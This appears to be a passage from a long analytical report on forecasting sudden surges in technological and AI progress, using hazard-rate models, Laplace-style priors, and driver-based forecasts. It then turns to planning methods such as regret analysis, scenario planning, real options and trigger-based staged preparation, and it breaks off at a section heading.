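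Suppose a metric grows by 10% a year, and each year it also has a 5% chance of a tenfold jump. The chance of ten years without a jump is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. The gain over the decade depends almost entirely on the number of jumps.

| Jumps in ten years | Chance | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.6 times |
| One | 32% | 26 times |
| Two | 7% | 259 times |
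| Three or more | 1% | 2,594 times or more |

The median gain is 2.6 times, the same as if jumps were impossible. The average jump factor in any year is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45, so the mean gain is (1.1 × 1.45)¹⁰, about 107 times. Nearly three-quarters of that mean comes from the 1% of cases with three or more jumps, and no case produces a gain of exactly 107 times.

So one number can't describe this forecast. The median gain also rises from 3.5 times after 13 years to 38 times after 14, because the chance of at least one jump passes 50% in the fourteenth year, although nothing special happens then. It is clearer to give the chance of a jump and the gain with and without one. Over ten years, there is a 40% chance of at least one jump, and the gain is 2.6 times without a jump and at least 26 times with one.

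The mean is also extremely sensitive to the hazard rate. AI Impacts found about a 0.1% chance per year of a large jump in a given trend, and Sempere estimated about 1% per year for technologies that will jump at some point.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of a jump in ten years | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.6 | 107 |

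### Estimating the hazard after a long dry spell

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a surge from the number of years a technology has gone without one. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next try after N failures and no successes is 1/(N + 2). The rule treats the record as if it began with one extra success and one extra failure. After 50 years without a surge, the chance of one next year is 1/52, and if none comes, the chance for the following year is 1/53. Multiplying the chances of no surge in each of the next ten years gives 51/61, so the chance of a surge within those ten years is about 16%.

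The rule's forecast depends on how the forecaster divides time into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this flaw with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a forecaster treats the decade as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. With ten yearly trials it is 48%, and as the trials get shorter it approaches 50%. The evidence is the same each time, but the choice of trial length changes the starting assumption. Before any data, one ten-year trial implies a 50% chance of an earthquake in a decade, while ten yearly trials imply 91%.

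Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by assuming that events arrive at an unknown constant rate and choosing a starting belief that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). After 50 years without a surge, the chance of one in the next ten years is therefore 17%. This is the same formula as Lindy's law, so it has the same weakness, which is that the forecaster has to decide when the period began.

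If the metric has surged several times before, those surges raise the hazard. If the record starts at the first event, that event doesn't count, because the record was bound to include it. If k more events followed over the T years of the record, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−k). For very strong earthquakes in Chile, the last three events give a 62% chance of another before 2030 under this formula and 76% under Laplace's rule with monthly trials. All 14 events since 1906 give 56% under the formula and 60% under Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The choice of rule therefore matters most when there are few events, as is usual with surges.

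Effort may also be a better unit than years, because solving a problem takes work. If the next ten years bring as much effort as the past 50, t and T are equal when measured in effort, and the chance of success rises from 17% to 50%. AI can compress effort far more than that. OpenAI's agents produced their 372 results on open problems "in a matter of weeks", as Hindustan Times put it.

Mathematical conjectures show the problem with measuring a hazard in years. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia stay open, taking unsolved ones into account. By its estimate, half are resolved within about 117 years, which is a hazard of 0.6% a year. The hazard barely changes with age, so a conjecture open for 50 years and one open for 200 each have about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade. Laplace's rule would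 give 16% for the first and 5% for the second.

At Bergal's rate, about 0.3 of 100 open problems should be solved in six months. In 2026 djbinder counted 32. The two lists differ, and Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved or especially hard, but such biases can't plausibly explain a hundredfold gap. By Sevilla and Erdil's formula, solving 32% of the problems would be normal if AI had added about half as much effort as mathematicians had ever spent on them, but nobody knows how to measure whether it did.

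### Starting from a lower chance

Sevilla and Erdil's formula and Laplace's rule are both too optimistic about ambitious projects in their early years. For human-level AI, counting from 1956, when the field began, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Tom Davidson replaced the 50% with a chance based on how long comparable projects have taken in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He applied the method to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

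The method has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the date when the trials began, the definition of a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. With Davidson's preferred setting for the last of these, a first-trial chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. The chance of success within the next t trials is then t/(N + n − 1 + t). Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Applying the formula to the 50-year dry spell, with a year of work at the old pace as one trial, gives these results:

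| First-trial chance | Next ten years at the old pace | Ten years with as much effort as the past 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 25% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 13% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 5% |

The lower the chance of success we assign to the first trial, the less we learn from a long run of failures. Fifty unsuccessful years should change a forecast a lot if the forecaster expected quick success, but only slightly if they expected the project to take centuries.

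Davidson based the chance of success in the first trial on other efforts. Eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects that succeeded had taken a median of 75 years, and the mathematical conjectures suggested a chance of about 1/170 a year. After allowing for failed projects, which are harder to list, Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak. With yearly trials, the central estimate gave a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

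Counting effort instead of years raised the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2036. Davidson treated each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial, so doubling the total counts as about 70 trials, whatever its starting size. This gave 8%, and trials based on growth in computing power gave 15%. Davidson averaged the approaches, with some weight on the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

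### When did the clock start?

Davidson started counting trials in 1956, but someone could start in 2000, when computing power equal to the brain's first became affordable, or in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial chance of 1/100, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 12% with a 2000 start, 9% with a 1956 start and 0.2% with a 5000 BC start.

The last figure is misleading because a year of ancient history contained far less research than a modern one. Davidson weighted each year by how fast technology was improving in the leading economies, so the 7,000 years before 1956 count as about 139 modern ones. This raises the chance from 0.2% to 5%. With a first-trial chance of 1/1,000, the result is 1.5% whether the count starts in 1956 or 2000.

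In Davidson's preferred version of the semi-informative priors method, a first-trial chance of 1/N is equivalent to an even chance of success within N − 1 years. A forecaster can therefore estimate how long such a project would typically take instead of estimating the first-trial chance directly. That estimate is still a guess, but a meaningful one. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* therefore seems to go too far in objecting that the method is useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning.

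A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a better objection: the chance of success should rise over time because technology improves. Davidson tested this with models in which developers must complete several steps in order. The hazard was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple version's. That result holds only for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to the goal, and a forecaster who has such evidence should use it.

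### Forecasting steps and waits

If a technology has improved in several steps, forecasters can use its history to estimate the wait for the next one. The Step And Wait model of Sood and colleagues does this by estimating a typical wait and a typical step size for each technology, using its own record and the records of all the others. A technology with many past steps gets a forecast close to its own average, and a brand-new one gets the group average.

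The model then adjusts the forecast for the technology's age, when it entered its market, how many rivals it has and its history of steps. Newer technologies take larger steps with shorter waits between them. Technologies with more rivals take smaller steps with longer waits, perhaps because they compete for the same money and researchers.

Sood and colleagues tested the model on five years of withheld data, comparing it with Moore's law (steady exponential growth), three S-shaped curves, two other models with irregular steps, a regression and a forecast of no change. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.13 means a typical forecast was off by about 14%.

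| Method | Median error without extra information | Median error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Moore's law | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Step And Wait had or tied for the lowest error on 10 of the 25 technologies. Its lead over Moore's law disappeared when errors were measured relative to the level of performance. It also did poorly on the surges that matter most to a forecaster. For LED lighting, its forecast was off by a factor of four, though every model compared was off by a factor of at least three. Step And Wait's low median error comes mostly from technologies that changed little.

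General Motors spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells before Tesla's 2006 car showed what lithium-ion batteries could do. Sood and colleagues suggest that the model could have warned the company, but their own estimates don't support this. They estimate long-run improvement, in logarithmic terms, at 0.19 a year for fuel cells and 0.06 for galvanic cells, the family that includes lithium-ion. A manager who relied on those rates would have kept backing fuel cells. The average for a broad family is a poor guide to when one of its members will take off.

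In the test, Step And Wait also predicted a single path, with each step arriving after its expected wait. The range of possible paths matters more for forecasting a surge. The same equations describe how waits vary around the average, so a forecaster could estimate the hazard by simulating thousands of paths and counting how many contain a large step within five years.

### Forecasts built from drivers

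A forecaster who knows what a surge needs can track the supply of those inputs. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model of this kind for transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the model, transformative AI arrives when this product passes an estimated requirement.

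All the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI drew them at random many times. The largest training run cost an estimated $61 million in 2023. In the simulations, spending then grew until it neared a limit set as a share of the world economy, and algorithms also improved up to a limit. Transformative AI arrived by 2030 in 57% of the simulations, with a median date of 2029, but in a tenth of them it had not arrived by 2084. The range is so wide because growth slows sharply once spending and algorithms near their limits, and if the requirement for transformative AI is still out of reach by then, the wait can last decades.

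Epoch AI also used a hazard rate to adjust the requirement. It treated transformative AI as an event whose rate of arrival rises with the size of the largest training run, and accounted for the years in which smaller runs had failed to produce it. We can infer little about a run of 10²⁶ operations from eight years of runs at about 10¹⁷, but more from a year at 10²⁵. This method is better than counting every year equally if a lack of computation was holding AI back.

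Most of the difference between Davidson's 8% by 2036 and Epoch AI's 57% by 2030 comes from Epoch AI's assumption that enough effective computation will produce the result, although the two forecasts are of slightly different things. Epoch AI did not present its figure as its overall view. A driver forecast can also go wrong if a single rate is wrong, as happened when Cotra underestimated progress in algorithms.

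Drivers work best for thresholds and for overhangs where the missing input can be counted. If a new method is catching up with an old one and data on its progress are public, a forecaster can estimate directly when it will overtake the old one. Other signs, such as a burst of funding or a weak model that starts to pass a test after a little training, can only raise or lower the estimated hazard.

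How much a warning sign should change the forecast depends on how often it is a false alarm. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of surges but also in 10% of ordinary years. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a surge by six, which raises a 5% hazard to 24%. Not seeing it lowers the hazard only to about 2%. Nobody has measured these frequencies for technological surges, so the forecaster has to guess them, but writing the guesses down lets people check them later.

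### Can a forecaster tell which field will surge?

At least one specialist foresaw the surge in mathematics. In late 2025 Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature, with "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved", a few of them famous. He was right about the field and the form of the surge, and OpenAI's release came within about a year, at the early end of his forecast.

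The best general clue to a future surge is how easily people or programs can check a result. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, pointed out that some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are far easier to check than to solve, and that this matters more now that reinforcement learning works on many kinds of task. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) explains why easy checking helps. In mathematics and programming, a program can check huge numbers of attempts with almost no effort. In healthcare and much business work, developers need experts or another AI model to judge the answers, which makes large-scale training difficult.

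Hard problems don't always have answers that are easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of one another's answers and found that they helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and contest mathematics. For questions of factual recall, a checker needs roughly the same knowledge as the solver. Matrix multiplication has a well-known shortcut for checking, although the paper lists it among the tasks without one. For n-by-n matrices, multiplying both sides by a random column of numbers exposes most wrong answers in about n² steps. Checking can therefore become easier in a field when someone finds a new test, and that change is a sign to watch for.

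Forecasting which field will surge next requires looking at how many targets it has, as well as how easily results can be checked. The seven optimisation records in METR's August survey were easy to check, but there were too few of them for a low success rate to show up as a surge.

Surges are also easier to see in some fields than in others. METR notes that when a field's progress can be reduced to a single number, the underlying problems are usually easy to check. Surges therefore show up first in such fields, partly because progress there can be measured. Epoch AI's set of open mathematical problems also leans towards fields of this kind, combinatorics and number theory, where it found the most problems that a program could mark. A surge in a field without such metrics could be under way for some time before anyone could prove it.

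When checks are easy but incomplete, a metric can surge without the benefit people wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts proofs and protein structures, which people can verify without understanding how the AI found them, with the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Software security has both kinds of problem, since a tester can quickly confirm that a flaw is real, but showing that a program has no flaws is much harder. A forecaster should therefore expect faster progress in finding flaws than in proving programs safe.

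### How many data points does it take to recognise a new rate?

Once a surge begins, the forecaster has to decide whether it is a one-time jump in level or a change in rate. How well they can tell depends on the noise in the measurements, their number and their spacing. If n measurements come d years apart and each has a typical error of σ, the typical error in the estimated rate is σ√12 / (d√(n³ − n)). Because of the n³ term, a few more measurements reduce this error a great deal.

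Anthropic's capabilities index had been rising by 13.6 points a year before the jump to Mythos Preview. Suppose each score has a typical error of 2.2 points, about half the range that Epoch AI gives on its own index, and a comparable new model appears every two months. The table shows how long the difference between the old and new rates takes to reach twice the error, if the old rate is well known.

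| Rate after the jump | Models needed | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the old rate | 4 | 6 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 10 months |
| 1.25 times | 9 | 16 months |

A change of pace takes much longer to detect in a slow series. METR tracked Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems. Its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. If the average gain doubled from 2026, it would take three or four more releases to be reasonably sure of the change. METR marks several other series as too sparse to show any change of pace, including the lists of famous problems by Hilbert and the Clay Institute.

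In the meantime, a forecaster can assign probabilities to both possibilities and adjust them over time. Grace's survey gives a rough starting point. Jumps of at least ten years occurred in 20 trends, and in 14 of those at least one jump coincided with a change of rate. But the 20 trends had 63 jumps between them, so as few as 22% of individual jumps may have brought a new rate. Even odds that a jump brings a new rate are a reasonable compromise.

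In the earlier example, a metric that gains two units a year jumps from 600 to 800. After a level jump it should keep gaining two units a year, and after a rate change it should gain perhaps ten. Suppose each measurement has a typical error of ten units, and the next three readings are 809, 818 and 827. Each reading shifts weight toward the explanation that fits it better, and the shift is larger when the difference in fit is larger.

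| Years since the leap | Reading | Weight on a rate change | Average forecast for year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 50% | 830 |
| 1 | 809 | 56% | 832 |
| 2 | 818 | 77% | 841 |
| 3 | 827 | 97% | 849 |

The first reading almost exactly matches the faster rate, but it barely changes the weight on each explanation because their predictions differ by only eight units after a year. By the third year they differ by 24 units, which is enough to nearly settle which explanation is right. The two explanations predict 810 and 850, and the early average of 830 is unlikely under either, so the forecaster should report both predictions with their weights.

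A surge in one metric is also evidence about others that share its cause. After the October release, forecasters should have sharply raised their estimates of the chance that each famous open problem in mathematics would be solved in any given year, since the same kind of system could attempt them all. The mid-November forecasts that put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 suggest that many forecasters did not raise their estimates enough.

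## How can an organisation plan without betting on one rate of progress?

An organisation with a forecast that gives probabilities for two possible rates of progress still has to decide how to use its money and staff. Suppose it can choose between three plans.

If an organisation reacts only when a surge hits, it pays nothing if progress stays slow and 100 in a surge, including the damage. If it prepares fully now, it pays 30 either way. If it prepares in stages, it pays 8 now for the groundwork and another 40 to finish once it sees reliable signs of a surge.

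Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, given what happened. In a surge, the best choice is full preparation, which costs 30, so an organisation that waited and paid 100 has a regret of 70.

| Plan | Cost if slow | Cost in a surge | Regret if slow | Regret in a surge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
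| Prepare in stages | 8 | 48 | 8 | 18 | 18 |

The statistician L. J. Savage suggested choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is staging, which is not the cheapest in either future but is never far from the cheapest.

Savage's rule ignores the probability of a surge. If it were only 1%, waiting would cost 1 on average and staging 8.4, but the rule would still lead to staging. Anyone who can estimate that probability, even roughly, should also compare average costs.

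| Chance of a surge | Wait | Prepare in stages | Prepare fully now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 15% | 15 | 14 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 28 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 32 | 30 |

Waiting is cheapest on average when the chance of a surge is below about 13%, staging is cheapest between 13% and 55%, and full preparation is cheapest above 55%. A 5% chance of a surge each year gives a 40% chance over ten years, which is well inside the range for staging. Because that range is wide, a forecaster needs only a rough estimate of the chance.

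### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Real decisions involve far more than two futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method called robust decision making, which they developed at the research organisation RAND. It uses regret to compare plans across a huge number of futures:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the ways of measuring success and the relationships that connect them.
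2. Build a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures, and run each plan in many of them.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, using the values of everyone with a stake in the decision, and pick a plan whose regret is small in most cases.
4. Have the computer search for futures in which that plan does badly.
5. Redesign the plan to cope with those futures, then test it again.

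Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on the conflict between economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One plan, No Increase, required rich and poor regions to meet pollution targets at any cost. It looked robust until a computer search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting pollution in poor regions cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. In that future, No Increase scored −7 on an index of human development and the environment, while the best alternative scored 6. The difference between the two scores, called regret, was 13.

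They then tried a plan called Safety Valve, which relaxes the targets if they cost more than 1% of a region's economic output. Its worst future had a regret of 8. In that future, the leaders of poor regions cared nothing about health and let epidemics kill much of the population. Lempert and colleagues note that people in a real planning exercise might reject this future as not credible. That judgement would be a crude probability estimate, so the method doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, describes a last step in which planners plot each policy's expected outcome against the probability of the scenarios that hurt it. The table of average costs above does the same for two futures.

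RAND had already used parts of the method for military procurement, higher education and environmental policy. The method's main weakness is that its set of futures can be too narrow. If every future in the model follows a smooth trend, the search can't show how a surge would affect the plan, so analysts have to include surges deliberately.

### Finding the futures worth testing

Scenario planning is an older way of choosing which futures to plan for. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recounts how the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, when he was one of its planners. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right, so managers came to rely on them, but they failed when conditions changed, which was when managers needed them most.

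Shell's first scenarios, in France, combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The result was four futures with conflicting strategies and no help in choosing between them. Wack's team learned to begin by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Wack compares the events already bound to happen to high water on the Ganges. Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river can predict high water at towns downstream days before it arrives.

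The team then worked out what each oil-producing country would want. If Saudi Arabia produced as much as oil companies expected, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Other producers with large reserves had similar reasons to limit output. The planners concluded that oil prices would rise sharply, although they could not say exactly when.

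In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers one family of scenarios with a disruption around 1975, and another in which the world avoided it. The second family was meant to show managers how much had to go right for their own expectations to hold. In one version, explorers had to find very large reserves in every region at once, producers had to sell all the oil that consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios, but a manager who had prepared for 1975 was still much better off than one who had prepared for steady growth.

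No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentation, so the planners built the next set around the managers' own worries. They also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

Wack is describing his own success, and other companies have found it hard to repeat. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them. Scenarios can also anchor people's thinking, because a vivid story is easy to mistake for a forecast. Lempert and colleagues warn that any small set of stories is bound to be wrong, and that a debate without data tends to go to whoever tells the best story. If the scenarios are labelled slow, medium and fast, most people will probably plan for medium.

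Assumption-based planning starts with the plan an organisation already has. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and work out which could fail within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events that would clearly show the assumption weakening. They then look for shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if it would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

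The Army used the method to plan 30 years ahead. To stop 16 experts from simply extending current trends, the researchers asked them to imagine they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's job was. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important.

The assumption that America's long-range weapons would stay effective looked vulnerable. The signposts were rivals demonstrating and deploying technology to defeat precision weapons or stealth aircraft, and the main shaping action was research to stay ahead of rivals. The same approach works for any plan that rests on an unstated assumption of slow progress. A college that offers a five-year training course, for instance, is assuming that machines won't do most of the job by the time its students graduate.

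Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for decades would show little without a rival plan to compare it with. They judge their method by whether planners find it useful, which is weak evidence. The evidence for the other methods is also largely examples that their developers chose.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Staging is attractive because it postpones most of the spending until the organisation knows more. Economists estimate the value of being able to wait using real options theory, which *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out in full. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory now or later has a similar option, which it gives up when it builds.

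Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) works through a simple case. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income from building now is worth $1,100 today, for an expected profit of $300.

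If the firm waits a year instead, it can build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. Halving that for the 50% chance and discounting it by a year gives $386. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would matter more than the risk of a low price.

Waiting does well in this example because the firm can still build after the news arrives. Pindyck points out that it may lose that option if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. With his numbers, a 23% chance of losing the market during the year of waiting would be enough to make building now the better choice.

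The staged plan in the cost table is an option of this kind. The organisation pays 8 for groundwork that lets it finish preparing later for 40. When the chance of a surge is 30%, staging costs 20 on average, compared with 30 for each of the other two plans. The organisation could therefore pay up to 10 more for the groundwork before staging lost its advantage.

Dutch water planners have used real options to compare ways of supplying fresh water to the country's south-western delta. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) mention this work and propose a method for making a sequence of decisions. Planners first define success in measurable terms. For each possible action, they then work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough and estimate when that might happen. They call this time the action's sell-by date.

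Planners draw possible actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can switch lines. They choose what to do now, keep open the later routes they may want, and set triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that commit the organisation to a planned action.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the lower Rhine. They defined success as no floods for 100 years, and water shortages no more than about once a decade. The existing system would meet that standard for about 30 years, and improvements would add about ten more. After that, one way of preventing floods was to install large pumps and keep the country's main reservoir lake at its present level, but this would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts. Planners can see such conflicts on the map before they buy the pumps. The case was only an illustration, with many simplifying assumptions.

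Planners who use adaptive pathways don't have to bet on one rate of progress, because they tie each action to a condition instead of a date. The Dutch scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. A dike that can cope with a rise of up to 35 centimetres would last until 2100 in the lowest scenario. In the highest, if the sea rose steadily, it would last only about two-fifths as long, but the next action would be the same.

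Haasnoot and colleagues, though, assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady pace when they estimated the sell-by dates. That is reasonable for a slowly rising sea, but a technology that surges could reach the point of harm almost as soon as it passes the trigger, leaving no time for the next action.

### Warning time and response time

A staged plan works only if the organisation has enough time to respond between the first reliable sign of a surge and the arrival of its effects. In that time, it has to reach a decision, find the money and people, and do the work.

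Suppose an organisation stages its preparation and the surge in the cost table comes too fast for it to finish. It pays for the groundwork and still suffers most of the damage, for a total cost of 98. The regret from staging is then 68, and full preparation has the smallest maximum regret, at 30. On average, waiting is cheapest if the chance of a surge is below 30%, full preparation is cheapest above that, and staging is never cheapest.

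The organisation usually won't know whether the warning will be long enough. If the chance of a surge is 30%, staging costs 20 on average with enough warning and 35 without it, while each of the other two plans costs 30. Staging is therefore worth choosing if the chance of enough warning is more than one in three.

AlphaFold's first leap in protein prediction came two years before its second, so an organisation that needed 18 months to adapt could have started after the first and been ready for the second. The same organisation could not have adapted in time for the October 2026 results in mathematics, which came with almost no public warning.

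How much warning a trigger gives also depends on the rate of progress. An organisation might need 15 months to prepare for AI that can do 64-hour tasks, and plan to start when AI can do eight-hour tasks. The time horizon would then have three doublings left. The organisation would have 21 months if each doubling took seven months, but only 13, which is too few, if each took 4.3 months. Lowering the trigger to tasks of just under six hours would give it 15 months at the faster rate, but would cause more false alarms. Neither trigger would work if AI jumped straight past both levels.

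An organisation can gain more by responding faster than by forecasting better. Suppose the chance of a surge is either 15% or 50%, the organisation thinks these equally likely, and its staged plan is too slow to work. Its best choice is to prepare fully, which costs 30. If better forecasting showed which figure was right, the organisation would wait at 15% and prepare fully at 50%, for an average cost of 22.5. If it instead learned to respond fast enough for the staged plan to work, its average cost would be 21.

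Once the staged plan works, the better forecast adds nothing, because staging is the cheapest plan whether the chance of a surge is 15% or 50%. A forecast would be worth more than the faster response only if it could establish whether the surge would happen, and forecasters can rarely do that.

### Which measures to take now

Dewar and colleagues use warning time to decide which actions an organisation should consider taking immediately. For each action, planners ask whether they will have warning that an assumption in their plan is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If both answers are yes, they can wait. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails. If they couldn't, they should consider acting now.

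Some measures are worth taking however fast progress turns out to be, so they don't need this test. A company that runs a lot of software, and worries that AI will uncover flaws in it much faster, might sort its measures like this:

| Kind of measure | When to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Useful at any speed | Now, without waiting for a forecast | A complete list of the software in use, automatic updates |
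| Worth holding ready | Agree the terms now, act on the trigger | A contract for emergency engineers, a plan for shutting down less important services |
| Must be in place beforehand | Now, if the likely damage justifies the cost | Backups that an attacker can't reach, separate networks for critical systems |

Shell's preparations for a fall in oil prices, which Dewar and colleagues also describe, included all three kinds. Shell cut the cost of a planned gas platform, which made sense at any oil price. It also avoided buying other oil companies while prices were high, and after the collapse it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Because a system for trading oil would normally take years to design, Shell began early and had one running when the price collapsed.

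An organisation can sometimes shorten a measure's lead time enough to hold it ready instead of paying for all of it now. Suppose a project needs five months for approval and six for the work, but the warning time is only nine months. If managers approve the project in advance, subject to a trigger, it takes six months from the trigger and fits within the warning time.

### Triggers that people can argue away

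That saving disappears if managers reopen the decision when the trigger occurs. Dewar and colleagues found that some signposts are easy to dispute. In one of the Army's possible futures, the United Nations took over from the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not prove that this was happening, and the researchers thought even seven in a row might not.

A trigger such as "AI progress accelerates sharply" has the same weakness. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in 2026, people disagreed for months about whether it was on trend or well ahead. Anyone who didn't want to spend money could have made a respectable argument for waiting. Lempert and colleagues note that decision-makers sometimes only pretend to be adaptive, to put off hard choices or leave them to someone else.

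A trigger is harder to argue away if it specifies a measurement, a value, the person who will check it and the action that follows unless someone overrules it in writing. But a strict trigger will sometimes go off when no surge is coming. In the cost table, a false alarm would add the extra 40, for a total of 48 in a slow future. Savage's rule would then favour full preparation, even if false alarms were very rare. Judged by average cost, with a 30% chance of a surge and enough warning, staging remains the cheapest plan unless false alarms occur in more than about 36% of slow futures.

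An organisation can also reduce the losses from false alarms by dividing the 40 into smaller steps, each with its own trigger, and taking the most reversible steps first. This works only if the extra decisions don't use up the warning time.

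## What do current preparations for sudden change in AI show?

Preparing for a surge means spending money during the plateau, when people are least willing to spend it. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that during an AI plateau, politicians see few new harms, and companies press them to cut rules in the hope of reviving growth. People who warned of rapid progress seem to have raised a false alarm, so politicians may ignore their next warning.

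Meanwhile, Leicht argued, the risks grow. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so developers can scale up the next good method quickly. People also keep adopting existing AI. The faults of the first chatbots did little harm because hardly anyone depended on them, but a new generation of AI would go straight into offices that already depend on the previous one.

The computing overhang builds slowly. Leicht's example is a world in which computing was 100 times cheaper when language models arrived. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, computing takes about 14 years to become 100 times cheaper, and becomes only 2.7 times cheaper during a three-year plateau. The political half of the argument is untested, because AI has had no long plateau since Leicht wrote, despite reports in late 2024 of a slowdown. Either way, it makes sense for governments to take Leicht's main advice and give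 regulators the staff, access and tools to follow the field themselves, because narrow rules can fail when progress changes direction.

### Scenarios that allow for a stall

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since described four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Listing possible speeds makes readers consider a plateau, but it gives a ministry no guidance on what to do, a problem Shell's first scenarios also had.

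Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three futures. Progress could stall if more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. AI could do most of the development work while people choose the direction and check the results. Or AI could design its own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it measures has so far followed the same rising curve. That is weak evidence, since a curve that later levels off would look the same at first.

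Adding capacity to check AI's work is useful in all three futures. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of the code became a new bottleneck. An organisation that adopts AI will probably need more of this capacity even if the models never improve again.

Public reports on AI also go out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, came out in January 2025, when reasoning models were new. By October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had therefore started publishing updates between the annual editions. If time horizons double every 4.3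 months, a published figure is too low by a factor of 2.6 after six months and seven after a year. Updates help readers notice a change sooner, but don't help them respond faster once they have noticed it.

### Anthropic's trigger for AI that speeds up AI research

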